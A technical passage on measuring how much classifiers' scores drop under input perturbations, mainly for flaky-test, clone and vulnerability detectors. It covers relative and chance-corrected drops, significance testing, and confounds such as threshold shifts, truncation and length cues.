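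Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to the newer ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the average Corruption Error fell from 100% to 76.7%. But the relative measure hardly improved between the two families of networks, so the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

### Averaging relative drops

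Researchers who test several models or perturbations can either average the scores and compute one relative drop, or compute a relative drop for each case and average those. The two results usually differ. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, mean success across all agents and rewritings fell from 32.8% to 20.4%, a relative drop of 37.8%. They report a mean relative drop of 36.2%, presumably because they averaged the separate drops. Averaging the scores first gives more weight to agents with high clean scores, while averaging the drops counts a fall from 10% to 5% as heavily as one from 80% to 40%.

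The gap is small there, but averaging over single examples can produce absurd results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%, while the reverse counts as a drop of 87.5%. If a test set contained one example of each, the average relative drop would be −306%, even though the average score hadn't changed. The relative drop is also undefined when an example's clean score is zero and its perturbed score is above zero. For a classifier, this includes every wrong prediction that a perturbation corrects. It is therefore better to compute *R* from scores over the whole test set.

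The number of examples also needs checking. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning* defines its drop rate using total correct predictions rather than averages, which works if the original and perturbed test sets are the same size. With five perturbed versions of every input and no change in accuracy, the printed formula would give a drop of −400%.

### Recalculating NeuroFlake's stress test

*NeuroFlake* reports enough detail for a complete worked example. Like FlakyLens, its classifier predicts either one of five causes of flakiness or "non-flaky". It combines GraphCodeBERT with the word features selected by chi-squared. The developers trained and tested it on FlakeBench, splitting the data into four parts so that no project appeared in both training and testing.

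*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) describes how FlakeBench was built. Its 280 flaky tests come from an earlier collection that people had sorted by cause. To find non-flaky tests, the creators took candidates from the same projects, removed any that shared a test class with a known flaky test, and ran the rest 100 times each. This produced 8,294 non-flaky tests.

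The stress test applied renaming, dead code and both together to a version of NeuroFlake whose training data included other perturbed examples. The table shows the results for dead code, with F1 in percent and changes in points.

| Class | Clean F1 | F1 with dead code | Actual change | Drop printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a background task | 60.11 | 57.78 | −2.33 | 2.33 |
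| Concurrency | 29.09 | 32.14 | +3.05 | 3.05 |
| Dependence on time | 66.67 | 54.85 | −11.82 | 11.82 |
| Unordered collections | 65.82 | 51.28 | −14.54 | 14.54 |
| Dependence on test order | 67.39 | 59.54 | −7.85 | 7.85 |
| Non-flaky | 99.97 | 99.92 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 64.84 | 59.25 | −5.59 | 6.61 |

The F1 score for concurrency rose by 3.05 points, but the paper counts the rise as a drop. This makes the average drop 6.61 points instead of 5.59. The paper treats the similar gain under renaming correctly, so this looks like a missing minus sign. The paper also reports that the score for unordered collections fell by 9.29 points under renaming, but the correct figure is 9.72.

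The relative drops follow from the corrected averages:

| Perturbation | Macro-F1 | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Relative drop without the non-flaky class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.84% | | | |
| Renaming | 60.51% | 4.33 points | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Dead code | 59.25% | 5.59 points | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Both | 56.73% | 8.11 points | 12.5% | 16.8% |

The paper's text describes the loss as "4-6%" and the earlier result for FlakyLens as up to "18.37%", but both figures are percentage points. The abstract uses the correct unit and gives a range of 4 to 7 points. Neither range includes the 8.11 points lost when the developers applied both perturbations.

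The last column is higher because the F1 for the non-flaky class barely changes. That class contributes almost 17 points to the macro-F1 under every perturbation, which raises the clean score without adding to the drop. A classifier that labeled every test non-flaky would have an F1 of about 98% on that class. The two groups are also unusually easy to separate in FlakeBench. Gültekin and colleagues trained two CodeBERT classifiers to tell flaky from non-flaky tests and found that they identified 261 of 263 flaky tests, even in projects absent from training.

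For someone who wants to know the cause of a flaky test, 11.6% is the more relevant figure for dead code. The F1 for non-flaky tests stayed nearly constant. A score of 99.92% on 8,294 tests allows for only about 13 mistakes, so dead code rarely made this version of NeuroFlake mistake a stable test for a flaky one, and most of the drop came from confusing one cause of flakiness with another.

The developers repeated the test after replacing the automatically selected word features with a fixed set. The clean macro-F1 was 60.26%. Renaming again lowered the score by 4.33 points, but the relative drop was 7.2%, compared with 6.7% for the full system, because the clean score was lower. The relative drop was 8.4% for dead code and 17.9% for the combination, compared with 8.6% and 12.5% for the full system. The paper concludes that the selected features improve robustness. The corrected figures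 support this for the combination, but show almost no benefit against either perturbation alone.

### Comparing NeuroFlake with FlakyLens

*NeuroFlake* compares these results with the published drops for FlakyLens. The paper gives FlakyLens a clean macro-F1 of 65.79%, and Rahman's *Research Statement* pairs nearly the same score with the largest drop. Assuming that this is the right baseline, the comparison is:

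| | Clean macro-F1 | Drop under renaming | Drop under dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroFlake, trained on perturbed examples | 64.84% | 4.33 points (6.7%) | 5.59 points (8.6%) |
| FlakyLens | 65.79% | 10.98 points (16.7%) | 18.37 points (27.9%) |

The baseline is slightly uncertain, because the six class scores that *NeuroFlake* lists for FlakyLens average 67.50%, not 65.79%. Using 67.50% would change the relative drop under dead code only slightly, to 27.2%. The two classifiers have similar clean scores, so the absolute and relative drops both show that FlakyLens lost about three times as much under dead code.

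That ratio doesn't show that NeuroFlake is three times as robust, because the two classifiers were tested on different perturbations. The 18.37 points are FlakyLens's largest drop, measured with decoys tailored to it. NeuroFlake was tested on the same two types of edits it was trained on, in different forms, and the NeuroFlake paper doesn't report that these were chosen to exploit the trained classifier's weaknesses. The gap might be smaller if FlakyLens were evaluated on NeuroFlake's perturbed tests, or if NeuroFlake were evaluated on decoys selected from its own attribution scores.

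The comparison also involves two versions of NeuroFlake. The version with the advertised macro-F1 of 69.34% was trained without perturbed examples, and the paper reports no stress test for it. The stress-tested version scored 4.50 points lower on clean inputs, slightly below FlakyLens. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single classifier achieves both the higher clean score and the smaller drop. It also doesn't show how much NeuroFlake's design, its training and milder perturbations each contribute to the smaller drop. Testing FlakyLens and both versions of NeuroFlake on the same perturbed inputs would help separate these explanations.

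## When relative drops mislead a comparison between models

A classifier that ignores its input looks perfectly robust, because its predictions don't change under perturbation and its relative drop is therefore zero. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) measures robustness as perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is one minus the relative drop. Laugros and colleagues pointed out that an untrained network with random outputs would get a ratio of 1, the value for complete robustness, so they compared ratios only between networks with similar clean accuracy.

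The simplest safeguard is to compare models that have the same clean score on the same test set, because every measure in this section then ranks them by perturbed score alone. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), a robustness test for AI agents, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one set of original tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much under perturbation. No adjustment for the clean score could reverse that order, although the set had only 25 tasks, so chance could have had a large effect on the result.

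Most comparisons involve models with different clean scores, and then the choice of measure can decide which one looks more robust.

### Correcting for chance

The chance level *c* is the score of a classifier that ignores its input. Subtracting it from the clean score in the denominator gives the chance-corrected drop:

chance-corrected drop = (*S*₀ − *S*ₜ) / (*S*₀ − *c*)

In an invented task with two equally common classes, *c* is 50%. Model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and model B's falls from 70% to 60%.

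| | Model A | Model B | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop | 15.8% | 14.3% | B |
| Growth in errors | 4 times | 1.33 times | B |
| Chance-corrected drop | 33.3% | 50% | A |

Suppose a classifier recognises the answer for a share *k* of the inputs and guesses on the rest with accuracy *c*, so that its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. The last row then shows the relative drop in *k*. Model A's *k* falls from 90% to 60%, a loss of one third, and Model B's falls from 40% to 20%, a loss of one half.

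Which row matters depends on the question. If every error does harm, the fourfold increase in A's errors may matter most. For use on perturbed inputs, A is the better choice because it still gets 80% right. Of the four measures, the chance-corrected drop best measures how much of a classifier's ability remains.

The correction can be large on real data. In the stress test by Naik and colleagues, where random guessing among three classes gives 33%, one model fell from 74.2% to 39.5%. The chance-corrected drop is about 85%, although the relative drop of 47% suggests that the model kept about half its ability.

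*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar formula for agents that learn to earn points in an environment. It subtracts a random agent's score in the original environment and in the modified one separately, because a modification may change how many points random actions earn. A classifier test with fixed labels needs only one value of *c*, since a constant prediction is right equally often before and after the perturbation.

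The tester still has to choose which input-ignoring classifier to use as the baseline. In the toy flaky-test data, always predicting "stable" gives 80% accuracy and flipping a coin gives 50%. Renaming lowered the "sleep" classifier's accuracy from 85% to 80%, so the chance-corrected drop is 100% with the first baseline and 14% with the second. The 100% figure describes the result better, because the classifier predicts "stable" for every test after renaming.

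The correction becomes unstable when the clean score is close to chance. In the same example, dead code lowered the accuracy to 20%, which gives a chance-corrected drop of 1,300%. A value above 100% correctly indicates a score below chance, but its size means little here because the clean score was only 5 points above chance.

### How the metric changes the comparison

When Xu and colleagues applied their full suite to Google Code Jam, 24.01% of CodeBERT's predictions went from right to wrong and 1.13% went the other way. Its accuracy therefore fell by 22.9 points, but its F1 fell by 74.2. The published precision and recall imply that about 195 of every 1,000 pairs were clones, which gives these approximate counts:

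| Per 1,000 pairs | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Clones accepted | 181 | 31 |
| Clones missed | 14 | 164 |
| Non-clones accepted | 9 | 88 |
| Non-clones rejected | 796 | 717 |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 74.8% |
| F1 | 94.1% | 19.9% |

Accuracy counts the 717 non-clones that CodeBERT still correctly rejected, but F1 leaves them out, so F1 mainly reflects the sharp drop in the number of clones accepted.

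The two metrics also have different chance levels. For accuracy, the best constant answer here is "not a clone", which scores 80.5%. That answer has an F1 of zero because it never finds a clone. The constant answer "clone" does better on F1. If *p* is the share of positive examples, its precision is *p* and its recall is 1, so:

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

With *p* at 0.195, this is 32.7%. CodeBERT's relative drops were 23% for accuracy and 79% for F1, but its chance-corrected drops were 133% and 121%. By both corrected metrics, CodeBERT did worse on the perturbed pairs than a detector that never reads the code.

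The formula also reveals a misleading result on BigCloneBench, where ASTNN lost 7.25 points of F1, the smallest loss of any trained detector in the study. The next table compares ASTNN with CodeBERT. The shares of clones and the last three rows are calculated from the published scores and error rates.

| | ASTNN | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clones in the test pairs | 79.5% | 13.7% |
| Clean F1 | 95.89% | 94.03% |
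| Perturbed F1 | 88.64% | 78.49% |
| Relative drop | 7.6% | 16.5% |
| F1 from calling every pair a clone | 88.6% | 24.0% |
| Chance-corrected drop | 99% | 22% |

ASTNN and CodeBERT used different selections of code pairs, and ASTNN's contained so many clones that labeling every pair a clone already gives a high F1. After the perturbations, ASTNN labeled 98.62% of the non-clones as clones, so its decisions had become almost useless, yet its relative drop in F1 was less than half of CodeBERT's.

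ASTNN's scores still depended on the code. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen clone pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-clone pair, and it is 50% at chance whatever the share of clones. ASTNN's AUC fell only from 96.69% to 91.12%, so clone pairs still usually scored higher than non-clone pairs, but nearly all pairs now scored above the model's fixed threshold.

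A second run is even closer to the failure that Laugros and colleagues described. When Xu and colleagues gave ASTNN one pair at a time instead of batches of 32, its F1 on the original pairs was only 88.83%, and the perturbations lowered it to 88.59%. Both scores are what ASTNN would get by calling almost every pair a clone, so the drop of only 0.24 points is not evidence of robustness.

### Stable scores can hide changed predictions

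GPT-OSS-20B, one of the prompted language models in the same study, gained 0.31 points of F1 on BigCloneBench in one run. But 7.5% of its predictions changed correctness, with 3.50% going from right to wrong and 4.00% from wrong to right. These percentages are consistent with 14 new errors and 16 corrections in a test set of 400 pairs, half of them clones. The model found 54 clones both times, though not necessarily the same 54.

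This case also shows a limit of the chance correction for F1. Half the pairs are clones, so always answering "clone" gives an F1 of 66.7%, well above GPT-OSS's 40.60%. Subtracting that baseline makes the denominator negative, which turns the small gain into a small drop. Yet the model's accuracy was about 60.5%, better than the 50% expected from guessing. It was right 82% of the time when it answered "clone", but it did so rarely, and the clones it missed lowered its F1. Accuracy is the better basis for a chance correction here.

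*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* separates the net change from the total amount of change. It uses Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*S*ₜ − 2 arcsin √*S*₀

The paper divides *h* by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, calculates it for each question and its variants, and averages both the signed and absolute values. For Mixtral-Instruct on factual questions, accuracy fell from 39% to 36%. The signed average was −0.04, but the absolute average was 0.16, so most of the changes cancelled out.

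Cohen's *h* avoids the relative drop's problems with single examples, but it doesn't correct for chance. In the invented example, the overall scores give an *h* of −0.48 for model A and −0.21 for model B before dividing by π, so A again looks less robust.

### Comparing a model with the trend

Another approach is to compare a model with others that have the same clean score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the harder set, but it also started 10 points higher.

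To remove that advantage, they fitted a trend to 78 image classifiers trained without any special robustness method. The fit is a straight line after converting both accuracies to log odds:

ln(*β* / (1 − *β*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*S*₀ / (1 − *S*₀))

Here *β* is the score that the trend predicts on the harder test set for a classifier with clean score *S*₀, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. Effective robustness is the distance from that prediction:

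*ρ* = *S*ₜ − *β*(*S*₀)

On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the line fitted almost perfectly. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million additional training images, was only 1.1 points above it.

A robustness method might leave a model above the trend line while lowering its accuracy on both test sets, so a positive value does not show that the method is useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured how much each method changed accuracy on the harder test set. They called this change relative robustness, although it is a difference in percentage points, not a relative drop. In a test on neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained on adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the trend line. Yet among ResNet-50 models, such training lowered accuracy on the harder frames by an average of 8.5 points.

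There is good evidence that clean scores often need this kind of control. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* tested nine language models on six datasets, using 24 versions of each question. The clean score explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave equivalent answers to all 24. Accurate models have less room to be inconsistent, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On film reviews, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of examples, whereas they would have been consistent on 33% to 54% if errors had occurred independently across versions.

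That strong trend comes from pooling easy and hard datasets, and models with similar clean scores can still differ greatly in robustness. On one reading-comprehension dataset, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. The gap is even wider in the clone study, where CodeBERT fell from 99.70% to 52.93% F1 on OJClone and xASTNN fell from 99.25% to 90.35%. A trend based on clean scores would predict almost the same result for both.

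Effective robustness therefore requires many comparable models and a check that they follow a trend at all. Two things can distort it:

- **Test sets aimed at one model.** ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker models scored near chance on it, while above ResNet-50's clean accuracy each extra point brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Decoy tokens tailored to one code classifier could bend a trend in the same way.
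- **Wrong labels and irrelevant features.** *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that label noise combined with nuisance features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on the new data. This is a serious concern for vulnerability detection, where Risse and colleagues found that about half of the "vulnerable" functions they read contained no flaw.

Even a good fit shows only what is typical of the models being compared. If they all rely on the same spurious cue, they can all lie on the line, with effective robustness near zero, and still have large drops.

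### Combining both scores in one number

*CHAOS*, the chart-reading benchmark, combines the clean and perturbed scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It averages this quantity over three levels of severity:

robustness = 1 − (1 − *S*ₜ) / ((*S*ₜ/*S*₀)² + 1/*S*₀)

The aim is to reward models that still do well after the perturbation, instead of looking only at the drop. At a single severity level, model A scores 0.886 and model B scores 0.815, so A ranks higher, as it does after chance correction.

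But the metric doesn't solve the original problem. A classifier that ignores its input and has 50% accuracy gets 0.833, higher than B's score. On a task with ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has 10% accuracy and gets 0.918, higher than A's score.

The formula gives a model with no drop a value of 1 only if it started with a perfect score, and gives a model that falls to zero a value of 1 − *S*₀. The paper incorrectly gives the range as 1 for any model with no drop and 0 for one that fails completely. Different pairs of scores can also produce almost the same combined number. For example, a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 40% to 33% both give about 0.79.

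### How certain is the difference?

A relative drop is a ratio of two scores from the same inputs, so its uncertainty depends on both. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by keeping the clean and perturbed predictions for each input together. The tester draws a random sample of inputs with replacement, equal in size to the test set, and recalculates the drop. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval.

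Pairing each example's predictions before and after perturbation reduces the standard error of the change in accuracy, because most predictions stay the same. For GPT-OSS on BigCloneBench, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, with a paired standard error of about 1.4 points. Treating the two sets of predictions as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points, which could hide a real change of moderate size.

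McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, asks whether accuracy changed by more than luck would explain. It uses only the predictions that changed correctness, *b* from right to wrong and *g* from wrong to right:

*χ*² = (*b* − *g*)² / (*b* + *g*)

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-OSS's 14 errors and 16 corrections give 0.13, so there is no sign of a change in accuracy. Even so, 30 individual predictions changed, which the test can't detect when errors and corrections nearly balance.

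When only a few predictions switch between right and wrong, an exact version of the test works better. It treats each switch as a fair coin toss. Jev, another prompted model in the clone study, lost about one point of F1 on OJClone. The percentages are consistent with four new errors and no corrections among 400 pairs. Four fair tosses all land on the same side one time in eight, so even a completely one-sided result can be weak evidence of a real drop.

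Both methods assume that the inputs are independent, but pairs of programs often are not. In one example from Xu and colleagues, renaming 15 identifiers in a single program made CodeBERT reject all 21 clone pairs that contained it, which is closer to one failure than to 21 independent ones. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole programs with all their pairs, or whole projects if tests from the same project resemble each other.

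Results for small classes need particular care. FlakeBench has only 37 concurrency tests, so each one is worth 2.7 points of recall. *NeuroFlake* reports a 3-point rise in F1 for this class when dead code is added, which may come from a single additional correct detection. The simplest counts that fit are 8 correct out of 18 "concurrency" predictions before the change and 9 out of 19 after it. Detecting 9 of the 37 tests gives a recall of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 40%. The one additional detection would also raise macro-F1 by half a point.

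### Numbers to report together

No single measure handles all these cases, but readers can calculate the one they need from a short record. The example below compares models A and B, using an assumed 400 test inputs and invented numbers of changed predictions. The 95% intervals, in brackets, use a large-sample approximation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 80% | 60% |
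| Chance level | 50% | 50% |
| Right to wrong | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong to right | 4 | 20 |
| Absolute drop | 15 points (11 to 19) | 10 points (6 to 14) |
| Relative drop | 15.8% (12% to 20%) | 14.3% (8% to 20%) |
| Chance-corrected drop | 33.3% (25% to 42%) | 50% (30% to 70%) |

The correction widens model B's interval considerably, because B's clean score is only 20 points above chance. The 400 inputs are still too few to tell which model lost the larger share of its ability. To compare them directly, a tester should bootstrap the difference between the two drops, using the same resampled inputs for both models.

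If the classes are unequal in size, the record also needs the number of examples in each class and separate confusion tables for the clean and perturbed data, so that readers can recalculate accuracy, F1 and the chance level for each metric.

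## Causes of a drop other than spurious cues

A large drop with a narrow confidence interval shows that the perturbation lowered the classifier's performance, but it does not show why. The edit may have moved the classifier's scores past a fixed threshold, pushed important code out of the input, or produced code unlike anything in the training data. Any of these can lower performance even if the classifier never used the cue the tester meant to remove.

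### A shifted threshold

Most classifiers score each input and compare the score with a threshold that the developer chose before testing. Suppose a clone detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives three clones scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three non-clones scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a perturbation halves every score, the detector misses all three clones and its F1 falls from 1 to 0. But every clone still scores higher than every non-clone, so a threshold of 0.25 would classify all six correctly.

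AUC and the best F1 help detect this. AUC is the probability that a random clone outscores a random non-clone. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 100% in this example. The best F1 is the highest F1 that any threshold gives on the perturbed inputs. Finding that threshold requires the test labels, so the best F1 is an upper limit on the F1 a tester could reach by adjusting the threshold.

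Xu and colleagues calculated both measures for their full suite of clone perturbations. FA-AST, in the table below, is a detector that represents code as a graph.

| Detector and data | AUC before | AUC after | F1 before | F1 after | Best F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, BigCloneBench | 82.53% | 83.34% | 39.69% | 38.43% | 78.42% |
| ASTNN, OJClone | 99.87% | 98.14% | 97.21% | 73.75% | 76.91% |
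| GraphCodeBERT, OJClone | 99.89% | 96.08% | 99.32% | 64.90% | 74.35% |
| FA-AST, Google Code Jam | 99.66% | 75.14% | 99.04% | 43.50% | 47.18% |
| GraphCodeBERT, Google Code Jam | 95.88% | 36.56% | 94.83% | 11.76% | 32.67% |

Jev's threshold on BigCloneBench is clearly wrong, since a better one would double its F1. The perturbation didn't cause this problem, because F1 was just as low before it.

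Threshold shift explains little of ASTNN's drop on OJClone, since the best threshold recovers only 3 of the 23 points it lost. Its AUC hardly fell, but a small fall in AUC can accompany a real loss of ability when clones are rare, and the published figures imply only about 67 clones in every 1,000 pairs. On average, the number of the 933 non-clones that outscore any given clone rises from about 1 at an AUC of 99.87% to about 17 at 98.14%, which creates many potential false alarms relative to the 67 clones to be found.

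On Google Code Jam, seven of the eight trained detectors with available scores fell to an AUC between 36.56% and 57.27%. Choosing the best threshold still raised their F1 by 5 to 27 points, which might look like a partial recovery. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed why it isn't. If a share *p* of *n* pairs are clones and a detector labels *c* random pairs as clones, then:

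expected F1 = 2*pc* / (*pn* + *c*)

The F1 of a detector with no information increases with *c*, the share of pairs it labels as clones, so it gets its best F1 by labeling every pair a clone, which gives 32.7% on this dataset. The seven detectors' best F1 scores were between 32.67% and 35.04%, so no threshold made them much better than this baseline.

Even if a classifier's probabilities remain accurate after a perturbation, it may need a new threshold to maximize F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best threshold for such a classifier is half its best F1. If a perturbation removes useful evidence and lowers the best F1 from 90% to 60%, the threshold should fall from 0.45 to 0.30, and keeping it at 0.45 adds to the drop.

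F1 can also change just because a detector flags more or fewer inputs. On a test set in which half the functions are vulnerable, a detector that flags a random half of them has an expected F1 of 50%, and one that flags them all has 67%. Going from the second to the first is a relative drop of 25%, even though neither detector can tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave language models vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated at 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with how often it judged both correctly. For classifiers that produce scores, a tester can avoid the problem by counting how often a vulnerable function scores higher than its repaired version, which requires no threshold.

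### Code pushed past the input limit

Many code classifiers truncate their input to a fixed number of tokens. CodeBERT, for example, keeps only about the first 510 tokens of a function. If a tester inserts 100 tokens at the start of a 500-token function, truncation removes about 90 tokens from the end. If those tokens contained the flaw, the original label no longer fits the code the classifier receives.

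Truncation is common even without a perturbation. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) shows a memory leak in the Linux kernel for which a model with a short input limit receives the same code before and after the repair, because the repair lies beyond the limit. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, found that 29.1% of functions labelled vulnerable were longer than 1,024 tokens. Eight of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers it covered used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer.

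To estimate how much truncation contributes to a drop, Xu and colleagues took clone pairs that a detector had originally classified correctly and compared those that a perturbation pushed over the estimated input limit with those that stayed within it. They matched the two groups by perturbation and by relative growth in length. The last two columns show the share of predictions that flipped.

| Detector and data | Inputs pushed over the limit | Flips within the limit | Flips over the limit |
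|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, BigCloneBench | 37.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| CodeBERT, Google Code Jam | 52.0% | 8.8% | 15.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT, OJClone | 16.1% | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| Mamba, OJClone | 3.4% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

These rates cover 46 perturbation settings, many milder than the full suite. Truncation could explain nearly all of CodeBERT's prediction flips on BigCloneBench, but very few of Mamba's on OJClone. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT often failed even when the whole program fit within its input limit.

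The comparison may overstate the effect of truncation. If two programs grow by the same proportion and only one crosses the limit, that one was probably longer to begin with, and long programs may be harder to classify for other reasons. A cleaner control would delete from the original program the code that the insertion would push past the limit. If this lowers the score as much as the insertion does, the lost code is enough to explain the drop.

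Truncation can also make a classifier look robust, because it cuts off any dead code that a tester adds past the input length limit. The simplest precaution is to use only inputs that fit within the limit both before and after the edit, although this excludes long functions.

### Length as a cue

Inserted code also makes an input longer, and a classifier may have learned to use length itself. Length is also a spurious cue, but not the one a tester is investigating when they insert the word "sleep". Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found a strong length cue in vulnerability detection. In the training data of PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Ranking the test functions by length alone gave an AUC of 81.3%, almost as high as the 83.6% of a trained CodeBERT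 detector.

Repairs usually add code, so this cue points the wrong way when a detector compares a vulnerable function with its repair. Bian and colleagues selected 133 pairs in which the repair was longer and everything fitted within the input limit. CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 12% of them. The researchers then added filler to the vulnerable version until both had the same number of tokens. They tried four kinds:

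| Filler | Filler raised the vulnerable version's score | Vulnerable version then outscored its repair |
|---|---|---|
| Real comments from other functions | 98% of pairs | 83% of pairs |
| Comments written by a language model | 86% | 51% |
| Unused variables | 95% | 71% |
| Comments containing only hyphens | 85% | 28% |

All four fillers usually raised the score, although none of them changed the flaw. When both versions had the same filler, the vulnerable one still scored higher in only 17% to 22% of pairs, so the difference in length mattered more than the presence of filler. But results varied widely between fillers, so none of them is a perfectly neutral control, and a tester should try several.

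Filler of equal length makes it possible to split a change in score into two parts:

length effect = score with filler − original score

content effect = score with the inserted text of interest − score with filler

*Signal or Noise?* (2026) used this method to study how extra instructions affect AI agents that do web development. The model Sonnet scored 4.2 points lower with the instructions. Irrelevant text of the same length lowered its score by 3.3 points, so the content accounted for only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. For two other models, the extra length did almost no harm, but the content lowered their scores.

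The same calculation applies to the earlier vulnerability study, in which misleading library calls lowered UniXcoder's F1 on Devign by 29 points. If the random dead code was as long as the calls, length accounts for 1 of those points and content for the other 28.

### Padding, tokens and formatting

Some drops come from how software prepares the input. ASTNN processes 32 pairs at a time and pads shorter programs with zeros so that all have the same length. It then takes the largest value of each feature across all positions, including the padding. If a feature has values of −0.4 and −0.2 in the real code and 0 in the padding, its maximum changes from −0.2 to 0. The prediction for one program can therefore depend on which other programs are in the batch.

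Xu and colleagues tested this by processing one pair at a time. On BigCloneBench, ASTNN's drop shrank from 7.25 points to 0.24, but only because its clean score fell to that of a classifier that always answers "clone". The drop grew from 64.23 to 66.18 points on Google Code Jam and from 23.47 to 27.79 on OJClone. The padding distorts the scores, but it can't explain the largest drops.

Renaming and reformatting also change how a model splits code into tokens. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example in which `.factorial` becomes the tokens `.factor` and `ial`, but adding a space after the dot produces `.` and `factorial`. The paper tested nine language models on repairing, summarising and translating code. Changing only the naming style, such as from `closestPair` to `closest_pair`, altered average accuracy by less than one point. However, the most accurate model switched between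 right and wrong answers on about 6% of inputs whose tokens had changed. If classifiers behave similarly, token boundaries can explain some prediction flips under renaming, but probably not a large average drop.

A perturbation tool may also remove a cue by accident. Bian and colleagues noticed that in BigVul, 59% of the functions changed by security fixes had spaces at the ends of lines, compared with 2.3% of other functions. Many tools parse code and print it again, which can delete these spaces. A classifier that relied on them would fail a renaming test even if it ignored names. To check for this, a tester can run the original code through the same tool with renaming switched off.

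### Unfamiliar input

A classifier may also fail because the edited input is unlike its training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that covering the sky in an image with a uniform colour may change a classifier's prediction even if the sky was unimportant, because the classifier has never encountered such an image. Renaming a variable to `VAR_0` may have the same effect on a classifier of code.

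*BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes a warning from earlier work that, without retraining the model, a tester can't tell whether a drop comes from the unfamiliar input or from the loss of useful features. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) report that replacing names with placeholders lowered the score of a CodeBERT model that summarises code from 19.50 to 13.75. The score measures overlap with a reference summary. A version trained on code with placeholders scored 15.83 on such code, recovering 2.08 of the 5.75 points.

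The part of the drop that retraining recovers does not measure unfamiliarity alone, because the retrained model may also have learned to use other evidence in the code. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes the related objection that a model trained on different data is a different model. Retraining therefore shows what a model can learn from the remaining information, but not why the original model failed.

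Testing the original model with several kinds of replacement names can help separate the effect of unfamiliar names from that of misleading ones. Shen and colleagues showed language models a program and prompted them to choose between its description and that of a different "donor" program. They then replaced the program's names with placeholders or with names from the donor. GPT-4o-mini chose the right description 98.98% of the time with the original names and with placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with the donor's names. Placeholders did not lower its accuracy, so the donor names must have misled it. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, placeholders lowered accuracy from 92.84% to 81.35%, and donor names lowered it to 52.39%. The loss of familiar names could therefore account for more than a quarter of that model's drop with donor names.

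If neutral names cause little or no drop, the tester should check that the renaming removed the information in the names. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tests whether a small classifier can identify a variable's role in a program from a language model's internal activations. Neutral renaming lowered that classifier's AUC by at most 1.7 points. A second classifier, based on names, served as the check. It fell from 60.2% to 49.2%, roughly chance, so the renaming had removed the useful part of the names.

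Another control is to make an edit of the same size to features that shouldn't matter. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this for models that classify samples from microbiome data. The researchers trained a separate classifier, used it to identify uninformative features, and perturbed only those. For code, a tester could rename the same number of variables, choosing ones whose names are equally common in both classes. A similar drop would suggest that the classifier is sensitive to unusual names in general. This control is imperfect because a feature that is uninformative for one classifier may still influence another.

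### An order for checking a drop

The quickest checks come first, because a fault in processing would affect all the later results.

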